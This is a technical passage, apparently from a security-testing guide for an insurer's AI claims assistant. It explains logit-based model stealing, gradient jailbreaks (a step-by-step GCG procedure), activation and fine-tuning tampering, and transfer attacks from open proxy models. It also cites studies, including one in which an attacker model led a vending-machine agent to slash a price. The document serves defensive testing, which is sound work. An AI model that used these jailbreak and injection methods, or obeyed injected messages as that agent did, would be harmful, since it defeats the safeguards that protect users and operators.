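Logprobs also leak facts about the model itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used them to extract one layer of several OpenAI models. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a fixed matrix of weights to get one logit per token. The number *h*, called the model's *hidden dimension*, is typically a few thousand, while a vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. The logits therefore contain only *h* independent pieces of information.

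For example, if a model has *h* = 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, each prompt produces five logits, but every set of five is a weighted sum of the same two columns of the matrix. Once an attacker has the logits for two suitable prompts, the logits for any other prompt are a combination of those two sets. To find *h* for a real model, the attacker collects logits for more prompts until every new set is a combination of earlier ones. In the open model Pythia 1.4B, this happened after 2,048 prompts, which matches its hidden dimension.

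OpenAI's API returned only the top five logprobs, so Carlini and colleagues used logit bias to bring other tokens into the list, four at a time, with a fifth as a fixed reference. For less than $20, they recovered the entire final matrix of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to a mathematical transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs, and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated it at about 4,096 for under $1,000. Their technique can also detect some model updates.

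OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them about the attack. It was about ten times cheaper with logit bias and logprobs together, so one proposed defence was to forbid using both in the same request. A slower version needed only logit bias. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of someone learning this one layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers.

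*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that moderately long lists of top logits reveal details of an input image that are irrelevant to the question the model is answering. The insurer already has its customers' photographs, so it learns nothing improper from such a list, but it would need to be careful about sharing the logits with anyone else.

The attack that stole one layer does not explain why today's leading models lack logprobs. OpenAI continued to return them for GPT-4o, and Google introduced them on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025, more than a year after the attack became public. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, promoted them as a way for developers to see why Gemini preferred one word to another. OpenAI stopped returning logprobs when it moved to reasoning models. Concern about copying may have contributed, but OpenAI gives no reason in its changelog.

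### What providers offer at the end of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September without support for logprobs or custom temperature and top_p values. Its earlier reasoning models, from o1-preview to the original GPT-5, did not return logprobs either. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a customer on OpenAI's developer forum says they used logprobs to judge how confident a system was in answers drawn from retrieved documents, but lost that measure when they moved from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

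Later GPT-5 models supplied logprobs only in part. Users in another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reported that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives failed with a server error. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 mini still failed. A logprob for the chosen token alone is of little use to the insurer, which needs the logprob of the token the model did not choose.

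The failing requests in that thread had reasoning switched off. According to OpenAI's model documentation, customers can still switch it off in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Customers can send a trial request to any of the first three to see whether it returns logprobs. The older models are a poor long-term alternative because OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o on 14 January 2027 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April.

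Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its main API, lists no logprobs parameter. Sitawarin and colleagues found none in 2024 either. Anthropic has also been removing sampling controls. Claude models released after Opus 4.6 do not support top_p or top_k, which keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts both settings and a custom temperature, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

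Google's Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities (logprobs), and this is intended, according to a reply to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's developer forum. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reply does not cover Gemini 4, so customers would have to test whether that model returns them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users of two preview models report that logprobs worked one day and produced an error the next. Google's newer Interactions API also omits logprobs deliberately, according to a reply to LossFunctionary in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. Even where Google offered logprobs, quotas could make them useless for testing. One user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached the daily limit after three calls.

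Buying the model through a cloud host does not necessarily provide access to logprobs. Microsoft's documentation lists logprobs, logit bias, temperature and top_p as unsupported for o3-generation reasoning models on Azure. Amazon Bedrock returns logprobs for models that customers import themselves, if they were imported after 31 July 2025, according to AWS's *Unlock model insights with log probability support for Amazon Bedrock*. An insurer could therefore get logprobs by importing an open-weight model, or it could run the model on its own servers and read every logit directly. Other hosts of open-weight models set their own limits on how many alternative tokens they return, and the insurer should check these limits before choosing a host.

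### Filter scores

OpenAI has added one partial signal while withdrawing others. Since 4 June 2026, customers can request moderation scores for both the input and the model's output along with a response. Each score shows how strongly a separate moderation model associates the text with a category of harmful content, so it reveals near misses that a blocked-or-allowed result does not show.

For a claims assistant, the scores are probably most useful for finding honest customers whom a filter might block. A vet's report may describe a gruesome injury, and a motor claim may include a threat from the other driver. If such claims score high, the insurer can plan for staff to handle them. It can also compare scores before and after changing a prompt, or track them over time to notice when customers' messages change.

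The scores are much less informative about prompt injection. A polite email that asks the assistant to mark an invoice as approved contains nothing violent or abusive, so a moderation model may rate it harmless. The scores also don't show the threshold at which OpenAI's own systems would block a request, or what its checks for misaligned agents would do. Charnock and colleagues describe a fuller, grey-box form of access to filters, in which evaluators would see how each safety filter reacted to a prompt before it reached the model and to an answer before it reached the user.

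When Claude declines a request, Anthropic's API may return a refusal marker, a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. The insurer can use these to separate refused trials from those in which the assistant assessed the claim and denied it. They don't include a score, so the insurer still cannot tell how close the other trials came to a refusal.

### Fine-tuning through an API

An insurer might fine-tune a model on past claims so it learns the company's terminology and style. This fine-tuning can weaken the model's earlier safety training.

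*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) shows how easily this happens. Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's API on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less. The second result matters more to an insurer, which has no reason to train on harmful examples but may assume that training on harmless ones is safe.

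The remedy is to run the same tests before and after fine-tuning. Suppose 10 of 1,000 hostile emails trigger a payment in the original product and 40 do so after fine-tuning. If the two rounds are treated as independent samples, the rise of 3 percentage points is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. An integrator could not have found this rise in the provider's own safety results for the original model.

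Fine-tuning can itself also be a test. Charnock and colleagues recommend it for eliciting harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts do not. Changing the weights directly, which the next section covers, is a more flexible way to do this. An insurer would need the provider's permission to train a model to behave harmfully.

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer complains that the change removes much of the appeal of OpenAI's services.

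Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes one of them on the last permitted day will be able to use the result for about a week. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four. An insurer that moves to it will have to reproduce its customisation through prompts and retrieved documents, then repeat its safety tests on what is in effect a new product.

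## Gradient-based testing with the model's weights

A log-probability shows a tester how close a hostile email came to triggering a payment, but not which words to change to bring it closer. A gradient estimates the effect of changing each word, for every word in the email at once. Computing one requires the model's weights, so an integrator usually has to build on an open-weight model to use this method.

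### Why a gradient needs the weights

If a model has a single weight of 3 and its score is the input times that weight, a small rise in the input raises the score by three times as much, so the gradient equals the weight. A language model applies billions of weights in successive layers. To find how its final score responds to a change in the input, software uses *backpropagation*, which starts at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying their effects together. Every factor in this calculation depends on a layer's weights and activations, which an ordinary API doesn't return.

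A tester without the weights can approximate a gradient by changing the input many times and recording the log-probabilities. For this reason, Casper and colleagues regard many black-box and grey-box attacks as inefficient or indirect versions of white-box ones. If a passage has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, there are about 2 million ways to replace one token, and a tester without the weights needs a query to score each one. A tester with the weights can estimate the effect of all 2 million in one backward pass.

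However, the estimates are rough, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes and text can only change by whole tokens. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but the token "refer" has to be replaced with a different token, such as "pay". This is the main reason gradient attacks work much better on image models than on language models.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) present a partial solution in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a short string of tokens that makes the model begin its reply with a chosen phrase. It uses the gradient only to suggest token replacements, then runs the model to check them. Zou and colleagues chose phrases that would begin a compliant reply to a harmful request. The insurer would instead target a call to its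 payment tool and put the string inside a test email.

The search minimises a *loss*, which is the negative logprob of the target phrase:

L = −[ln *p*(t₁ | x) + ln *p*(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + ln *p*(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_(H−1))]

Here x is everything the model reads, including the string, and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the target phrase. The loss is 6.9 if the model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing the payment call, and 0.69 if the chance is 50%.

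| Step | What the tester does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gradient | Represents each token in the string as a list with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, then computes how the loss responds to each entry | Weights |
| 2. Shortlist | Keeps the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients at each of 20 positions | The gradients from step 1 |
| 3. Re-scoring | Draws 512 single-token replacements at random from the shortlists and measures the loss for each | Logprobs of the target phrase |
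| 4. Repeat | Keeps the replacement with the lowest loss and returns to step 1, for 500 rounds | The scores from step 3 |

Suppose the current token has a gradient of 0.4 and a possible replacement has a gradient of −1.6. The predicted change in the loss is −2.0, but the true loss might fall by only 0.3, or rise, so GCG re-scores its candidates. A tester without the weights could choose replacements at random and re-score them through an API that returned logprobs for supplied text. The simpler variant of PAL described earlier worked roughly this way.

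The loss is useful even if no attack succeeds. If 500 rounds reduce it from 13.8 to 4.6, the chance of a payment has risen from one in a million to one in 100. The insurer can run the same search on two system prompts, or two models, and compare how far the loss falls.

Re-scoring takes up most of the computation, as Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) explain in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models Using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*. A full search runs the model on 256,000 candidates, and running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. On a GPU that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the search takes about 15 minutes for a model with 7 billion weights and 100 tokens per candidate. It takes about 125 hours for a model with 70 billion weights that reads 5,000 tokens of policy and correspondence per candidate.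 Storing the results for text that comes before the string can reduce these times considerably.

Biswas and colleagues avoid most of the re-scoring by letting each position hold a blend of tokens, such as 70% of one and 30% of another. Gradient descent can then adjust every position at once, and at the end the method picks the token with the largest weight at each position. They report higher success rates than three earlier methods on five open models.

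In 2023, GCG made Vicuna-7B produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases and Llama-2-7B-Chat in 57%. AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient method that considers replacements at only one position per round, succeeded in 25% and 3% of cases with the same number of candidates. Zou and colleagues also added up the losses for 25 harmful requests to search for a single string that worked on all of them. On 100 new requests, such strings succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 84% against Llama 2, though both models are small and long out of date.

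### Newer results

Success rates for GCG vary widely even on the same model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published figures for Llama-2-7B that range from 23.7% to 88%, and suggests that randomness in the search is a likely cause.

Larger models also seem harder to attack this way. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured success rates of 62.6% on a model with half a billion weights, 39.9% on one with a billion, and 4.0% on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. On requests for harmful code, the rate on GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3%. But they tried only about 20,000 candidates per search, less than a tenth of the 2023 number, and the three models differ in much more than size. The 4.0% rate may therefore be due as much to the limited search as to the model's resistance.

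The success rate also depends heavily on the scoring rule. On the smallest model, it was 93.3% when every reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether each reply was harmful.

A search can also lower the loss without producing the behaviour the tester wanted. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), GCG strings made two Qwen models answer compliantly, but about unrelated subjects such as fitness tips and Marvel characters. An insurer can largely avoid this problem because its target is the harmful action itself, a payment order for a particular amount.

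The search methods are improving again, with help from AI. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, that received a library of 33 existing attack methods and repeatedly wrote and tested new ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI designed to filter other models' inputs and outputs. An attack succeeded if it made the model skip its reasoning and declare a harmful request safe. The best existing method succeeded on 48% of 40 held-out requests, and the best new one on 80%.

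The other main target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, is closer to the claims assistant. It is a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training against prompt injection, and the test was whether a string in untrusted text could make it print "Hacked". The best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time and the best new one 100%, although the agents had developed the new one on smaller, unrelated models. The computing budget was 10^18 operations, about 40 minutes on the GPU assumed above. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning older methods. If a tester runs only the 2023 version of GCG and finds nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the model resists such attacks.

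### Changing the model and reading its activations

A tester with the weights can also search for failures in the model's activations instead of its input text. In an *activation attack*, the tester uses the gradient to find a small addition to one layer's activations that produces a payment call. The gradient is much more dependable here than it is for text because activations vary continuously. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures are also easier to find this way because the inner layers represent ideas more abstractly than words do. But a successful activation attack is only a warning of possible fraud, because there may be no email that would change the activations in the same way.

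A tester can also change the weights by briefly retraining the model to see whether an ability it seems to lack comes back. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared such tests with ordinary attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods of *unlearning* (further training meant to remove particular knowledge) to suppress what Llama-3-8B-Instruct knew about dangerous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models.

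They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five, including GCG, changed only the input, while the other six tampered with the model by perturbing its activations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it. They measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, where guessing would score about 25%.

Representation rerouting, one of the best unlearning methods, reduced the model's score from 70% to 26%. The best input attack raised it only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A tester who used only input attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone.

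On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. Che and colleagues also tried a private input attack from the UK AI Security Institute, whose details most of the team did not know, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. Fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and against six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points.

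Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of what unknown input attacks might achieve. They found similar results for jailbreaks on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests. All nine derive from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so larger models may behave differently.

For an insurer, the estimate is often too cautious to be useful. Any capable model can be trained to pay every claim, but doing so doesn't show whether an email could make it do the same. Retraining is more useful for detecting hidden knowledge. Suppose the insurer fine-tuned a model on past claims and later trained it not to reveal customers' medical details. A few steps of retraining on harmless examples could show whether the details are still in the weights.

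A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's activations without changing them. A tester trains it to predict some fact from the activations, then checks it on new inputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics. If no probe can tell from the activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, the model probably cannot adjust its answers to the user's politics.

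The insurer could do the same for discrimination by postcode. It would collect activations at the point where the assistant decides a claim, then train a probe to predict the ethnic make-up of the customer's area. If the probe failed, that would be evidence that the information is not available to the decision, although a better probe might still find it. A successful probe would show only that the information is present, so to find out whether it affects payments, the insurer would have to change the postcode, or the activations that represent it, and see whether the decision changed.

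White-box tools have not yet proved better than black-box tools at finding hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator then questioned each model with various tools and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, none of which used the model's internals, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. On the models that were easiest to audit, white-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. One white-box tool, which pushed the activations towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

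This comparison is fairer for today's automated investigators than for skilled people, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence from a tool. Their best black-box tools also need unusual control over the input. One makes the model continue raw text outside the chat format, and another writes the opening words of the model's reply. A hosted chat API may allow neither, but anyone running an open-weight model can do both.

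### Whether integrators need white-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, even if the system's users will have only black-box access. Gradients make the search for failures more efficient and help find unintelligible strings that a person would be very unlikely to try. Examining the model's internals can also provide evidence that a failure is absent, which no finite set of queries can. They focus mainly on outside audits of AI developers and acknowledge that black-box and human attacks are competitive against language models.

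An integrator could object that its attackers don't have gradients either. A fraudster writing to the claims assistant sees only the reply, while the insurer can also see the system prompt and every tool call, so its black-box tests already use more information than the attacker has. Fraudsters may never find a string that only a gradient search can find. Simple defences may also stop the strings that GCG finds. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) describes them as incoherent text that existing defences easily detect, and the insurer could send any email full of gibberish to its staff.

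But attackers outnumber a test team and have more time. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1-in-50,000 chance of finding an email that works. A team that makes 5,000 attempts before launch has about a 10% chance of finding one, while fraudsters who make 200,000 attempts over the following year have a 98% chance. A more efficient search could help the team make up for having fewer attempts. Filtering out gibberish is not a lasting defense, because the method Turbal and colleagues propose produces coherent attacks without needing direct access to gradients.

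The reply depends on gradient search being stronger than the methods attackers use. If it is, a thorough search that finds nothing suggests, but cannot prove, that attackers will find little. Che and colleagues provide evidence of this kind for fine-tuning, but the evidence for gradient search over text is much weaker.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with success rates above 90%. They tried gradient attacks, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes changes, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They called gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommended the other three methods. On a selected set of scenarios, the language-model search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants together succeeded every time.

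Against Meta-SecAlign, stock AgentDojo attacks succeeded only 2% of the time, while their language-model search succeeded 96% of the time without gradients. *Claudini* reports 100% against the same model, but on a different and simpler task. Both methods exposed a weakness that the stock attacks had missed, and adapting the attack to the target made far more difference than having the gradient.

Automated attackers have since outperformed people on at least one test, again without gradients. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker trained by OpenAI that refines each attack over a limited number of attempts, often guided by token log-probabilities. In prompt-injection scenarios from a 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, it succeeded considerably more often than the human competitors. GPT-5.5 as the attacker roughly matched the humans when it could not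 query the target and did better when it could.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending-machine business in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then sent the live agent a message whose fabricated data made it appear to come from an administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find attacks that GPT-Red does not try. Their newer model, GPT-5.6, was much more resistant, with an attack success rate below 4% in the competition scenarios.

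OpenAI has its own models' weights, so it could have used gradients to attack them. Wallace and colleagues instead used a very large amount of computing to train GPT-Red, an attacker that does not need gradients. They say that gradient-based and similar search methods often need many queries and adapt poorly to new models and settings, although they regard these methods as complementary. An insurer cannot train its own GPT-Red, but it can use a strong general model as the attacker.

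Black-box attacks that take little effort still work on some recent models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used automated red-teaming without a human expert. The strongest family of attacks, which includes TAP, produced jailbreaks for 8.8% of harmful goals on Fable 5.1, 8.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. At least four of five judge models had to confirm each success. Most successes came within one or two revisions.

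None of these experiments directly compares gradient search with human testers on a leading closed model. On present evidence, though, an insurer worried about hostile emails should spend first on adaptive automated attacks and skilled human testers. Testers without gradients have broken most of the defences they tried, so lacking gradients is a poor excuse for finding nothing. The case for white-box access is stronger when the insurer needs evidence about knowledge hidden in the model or the basis of a model's decision, although the tools for this are immature.

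The objection fails if the product uses an open-weight model. A fraudster who learns or guesses which model it is can download the same weights and run GCG on them. The fraudster would still have to guess the insurer's system prompt, but the insurer can't assume that attackers lack access to gradients. Even attacks on closed models can begin on an open one, as the next section explains.

### Choosing an open-weight model

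Providers of closed models do not give ordinary customers the weights, so an insurer that wants full white-box access has to build its product on an open-weight model. Controlled access for outside evaluators is a separate arrangement, which a later section covers.

The insurer can then run every test described so far, with its own filters on or off and without a provider's rate limits or account suspensions. Gradients cannot pass through retrieval software or a payment system, so the insurer would hold the retrieved documents fixed during the gradient search, then test the resulting email on the whole product.

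The insurer also gets a fixed version of the model, because the weights on its own servers change only when it changes them. It still has to test the model in the exact form it runs. Companies often store weights at lower precision to save memory (*quantisation*), and Che and colleagues cite evidence that this can undermine unlearning.

Hosting is expensive. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is more than one 80-gigabyte GPU can hold, and computing gradients takes more memory. If GPUs cost $3 an hour, running two all year costs about $52,600. By comparison, API fees for 100,000 claims would be $1,500 at the 1.5 cents per claim calculated earlier. The insurer could instead pay a cloud host by the token to run the open model and rent GPUs only for testing, but it would have to check that the host was running the same weights it had tested.

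The insurer also has to supply the safeguards that a provider would otherwise run around the model. Ready-made filters offer only limited protection. Nasr and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors, and their automated search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, but for the insurer, the limits that the payment software itself enforces matter more.

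Safety training in open-weight models is also easy to remove. *TamperBench* (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences largely fail. Customers who email the insurer cannot alter the copy on its servers, but anyone can publish an altered copy under a similar name, so the insurer should download the weights from the original developer and verify the files.

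Finally, the strongest models are closed, so the insurer will probably give up some capability by choosing an open one. It can measure the loss by running the same realistic claims through both products. If the closed model makes mistakes on 0.3% of claims and the open one on 0.5%, the open model makes 200 more mistakes per 100,000 claims. Detecting a difference that small takes about 10,000 trials on each model, and even with that many, the difference is only slightly more than twice its standard error.

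## Testing an open model as a stand-in for a closed one

An insurer that builds on a closed model cannot compute gradients on it, but it can run a gradient search on an open-weight model and try the resulting emails on the closed one. The open model is called a *proxy model*, and an attack that also works on the closed model has *transferred*. The method depends on the two models sharing weaknesses, and published estimates of how often attacks transfer range from almost never to almost always.

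### Running the test

The tester first puts the open model into a copy of the claims assistant, with the same system prompt, tools and retrieved documents as the real product. The tester then uses a gradient search to look for hostile emails that cause the copy to order a payment. The tester sends the successful emails to the real product, connected to a dummy payment system, and counts how many wrong payments result.

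Suppose the search produces 200 emails, of which 120 trigger a payment on the proxy and 30 of those also trigger one on the hosted model. The transfer rate is 25% if the tester divides by 120 and 15% if the tester divides by 200. Researchers use both definitions, so their figures are not always comparable. The tester should also send the hosted model the same emails without the strings the search added. If 20 of the 30 still trigger a payment, the proxy helped with only the other ten.

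Some adversarial strings found using the open model fail on the closed model for reasons unrelated to safety. The search chooses tokens from the open model's vocabulary, and the closed model may split the same characters into different tokens.

The main practical advantage is that few queries reach the provider. The insurer sends 120 attacks to the hosted model, few enough that rate limits and fees hardly matter. PAL, the logprob-guided attack described earlier, used up to 25,000 queries for a single request. The insurer's 120 emails still count as prompt injection under the provider's terms, so it needs the same permission as for any other attack.

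### Why attacks transfer

It is surprising that strings from a gradient search transfer to another model at all, since they are usually gibberish and the search does not use that model. A plausible explanation is that models trained on similar text represent requests in similar ways, including whether a request should be refused. A string that disturbs this representation in one model may then disturb it in another.

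Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for measurable signs of this in four open models with between 1 and 13 billion weights. They used the *refusal direction*, which other researchers had discovered by comparing a model's activations on two sets of requests:

v = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

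Adding v to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting v makes it more likely to answer harmful ones. If *a* is the activation for a request and *a′* is the activation for the same request with a string added, the string's *push* away from refusal is a·v − a′·v.

Ball and colleagues used GCG to make 100 strings for each of 100 harmful questions, then tried every string on the other 99 questions, for a total of 990,000 trials per model. A stronger push predicted success on all four models and was the best predictor on three. With the other measured factors at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 21 on Qwen 2.5. Similarity in meaning between the question a string was made for and the question it was tried on explained less than 5% of the variation.

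Those trials concern transfer between questions on the same model. The team tested transfer between models only with Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Strings from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's strings did on Llama 3.2, where they rarely worked. This is a reason to choose a proxy that is hard to jailbreak. Some strings also failed on the question they were made for but worked on others, so the insurer should try each string in every test email.

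When Ball and colleagues changed the GCG search to reward a strong push away from refusal, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. The increase is small but supports their explanation. A larger concern for the insurer is that the explanation may not cover prompt injection. The claims assistant orders payments as part of its job, so a hostile email may get it to order one without pushing the model away from refusal. The experiments used only harmful questions, so they did not test this case.

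Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts and found two predictors of whether a jailbreak transfers from a proxy model to another model. The first is how strongly the jailbreak works on the proxy, averaged over ten answers. The second is how similarly the two models represent harmless text, which they measured by finding each harmless prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's activations and calculating how much the two sets overlapped. A jailbreak's strength on one model was a fairly good predictor of its success on the other for every very similar pair and some dissimilar ones.

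The insurer cannot measure the second predictor on a closed model because it cannot read the model's activations. It can use the first predictor by sending the hosted model the emails that nearly always trigger a payment on the proxy, and then those that only occasionally do.

The same researchers also made each proxy more like its target by training it on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Jailbreaks then transferred better in all three pairs of models they tried. The targets were open models, but the training needs only the target's text answers, so it could work on a hosted model too. An insurer would first have to check whether the provider lets customers train other models on its outputs.

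### Transfer compared with search on the target

A tester with text-only access could skip the proxy and search for adversarial inputs by querying the hosted model directly. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, tried both approaches on the same closed models. They took 57 photographs that every model recognised correctly and altered them slightly to try to stop the model recognising the object. A fraudster might alter a photograph of a car in a similar way to hide old damage.

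The transfer attack computed the alterations on three open CLIP models, which match images with descriptions. The search attack changed a random square of the image, asked the target to compare the old and new versions, and kept the change if the answer favoured the new version. It was allowed 1,000 queries per image. A combined attack started the search from the image produced by the transfer attack.

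| Target | Search alone | Transfer alone | Transfer, then search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% |

The same three proxies worked much better on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's models process images with a component very similar to CLIP. If so, the proxies happened to have a component like the one in the target models, which an insurer could not have known in advance.

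Adding the search raised the number of successful images from 41 to 46 on GPT-5 mini and from 18 to 37 on Claude Opus 4. Search alone succeeded on 15 images on Claude Opus 4, so the two methods used separately could have succeeded on at most 33. The search is random, so luck may explain part of the difference. More probably, some transferred images that failed were already close to working, and the search changed them enough to succeed.

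Applying these percentages to hostile emails would be a mistake, because gradients work much better on images than on text. Zhang and colleagues also did not try transfer in their text experiments, which compare text-guided search with search guided by logprobs.

The prompt injection test used 56 cases built from AgentDojo, and an attack succeeded if the model called the malicious function. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 23.2% before any search, 75.0% after a text-guided search and 76.8% after a search with logprobs. The last two figures differ by one case. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, which offers no logprobs, text-guided search raised the rate from 26.8% to 62.5%.

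Zhang and colleagues tested jailbreaks on 50 harmful requests, with at most 200 queries each. Text-guided search succeeded on every request for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and on 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. On GPT-4.1 mini it succeeded on 98%, compared with only 56% for search with logprobs. The team thinks the logprob method may have triggered the model's defences by pushing it to start its reply with open compliance. These searches began from templates that other researchers had tuned to particular models. From a random start, the success rate for Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell to 78%.

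Logprobs helped more with images than with text. On GPT-4o mini, search succeeded on 87.7% of images with logprobs and 50.8% without them, although on one large Llama model logprobs made the results worse. An insurer worried mainly about the text of hostile emails therefore loses less if logprobs are withdrawn than one worried about doctored photographs.

Text-guided search requires a target model that will compare jailbreaks when asked. Less capable models chose badly, and GPT-4o mini refused to compare jailbreaks at all. A fraudster who can only email the claims assistant would also struggle to ask it for such comparisons, but the insurer can ask the model directly through its API account.

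### How uneven transfer is

The choice of proxy can greatly change the results of text attacks. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small generator on 1,686 GCG attack strings from three open models, the largest with 8 billion weights. The generator wrote 100 new strings for each harmful request. At least one of the 100 worked for 99% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o.

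Rajput and Subramanyam ran an earlier generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, for comparison. Its success rate was 98% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on GPT-4o when all its training strings came from one Llama 2 model. Adding strings from two more open models raised its rate on GPT-4o to 22%. A tester who had used only the Llama 2 strings would have thought GPT-4o almost immune. Rajput and Subramanyam credit their own higher rate to drawing on three model families. That is plausible, but their generator also works differently, and about three-quarters of its training strings came from a single model.

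The success rate also depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed per request. On Llama 2 13B, it was 96% with 100 strings, 48% with 15 and 5% with one. The higher figure is relevant to the insurer because a fraudster can send a hundred emails, but it is a poor estimate of the chance that any particular email will transfer.

In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried strings from three open models on newer closed models and measured lower success rates. Depending on the source model, the strings succeeded on 1% to 22% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3% to 11% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini. Strings from Llama 3, the hardest of the three source models for this attack to jailbreak, did best, averaging 15% across three closed targets. Strings from Vicuna, which is much easier to jailbreak, averaged 2%. This fits the lopsided transfer that Ball and colleagues found.

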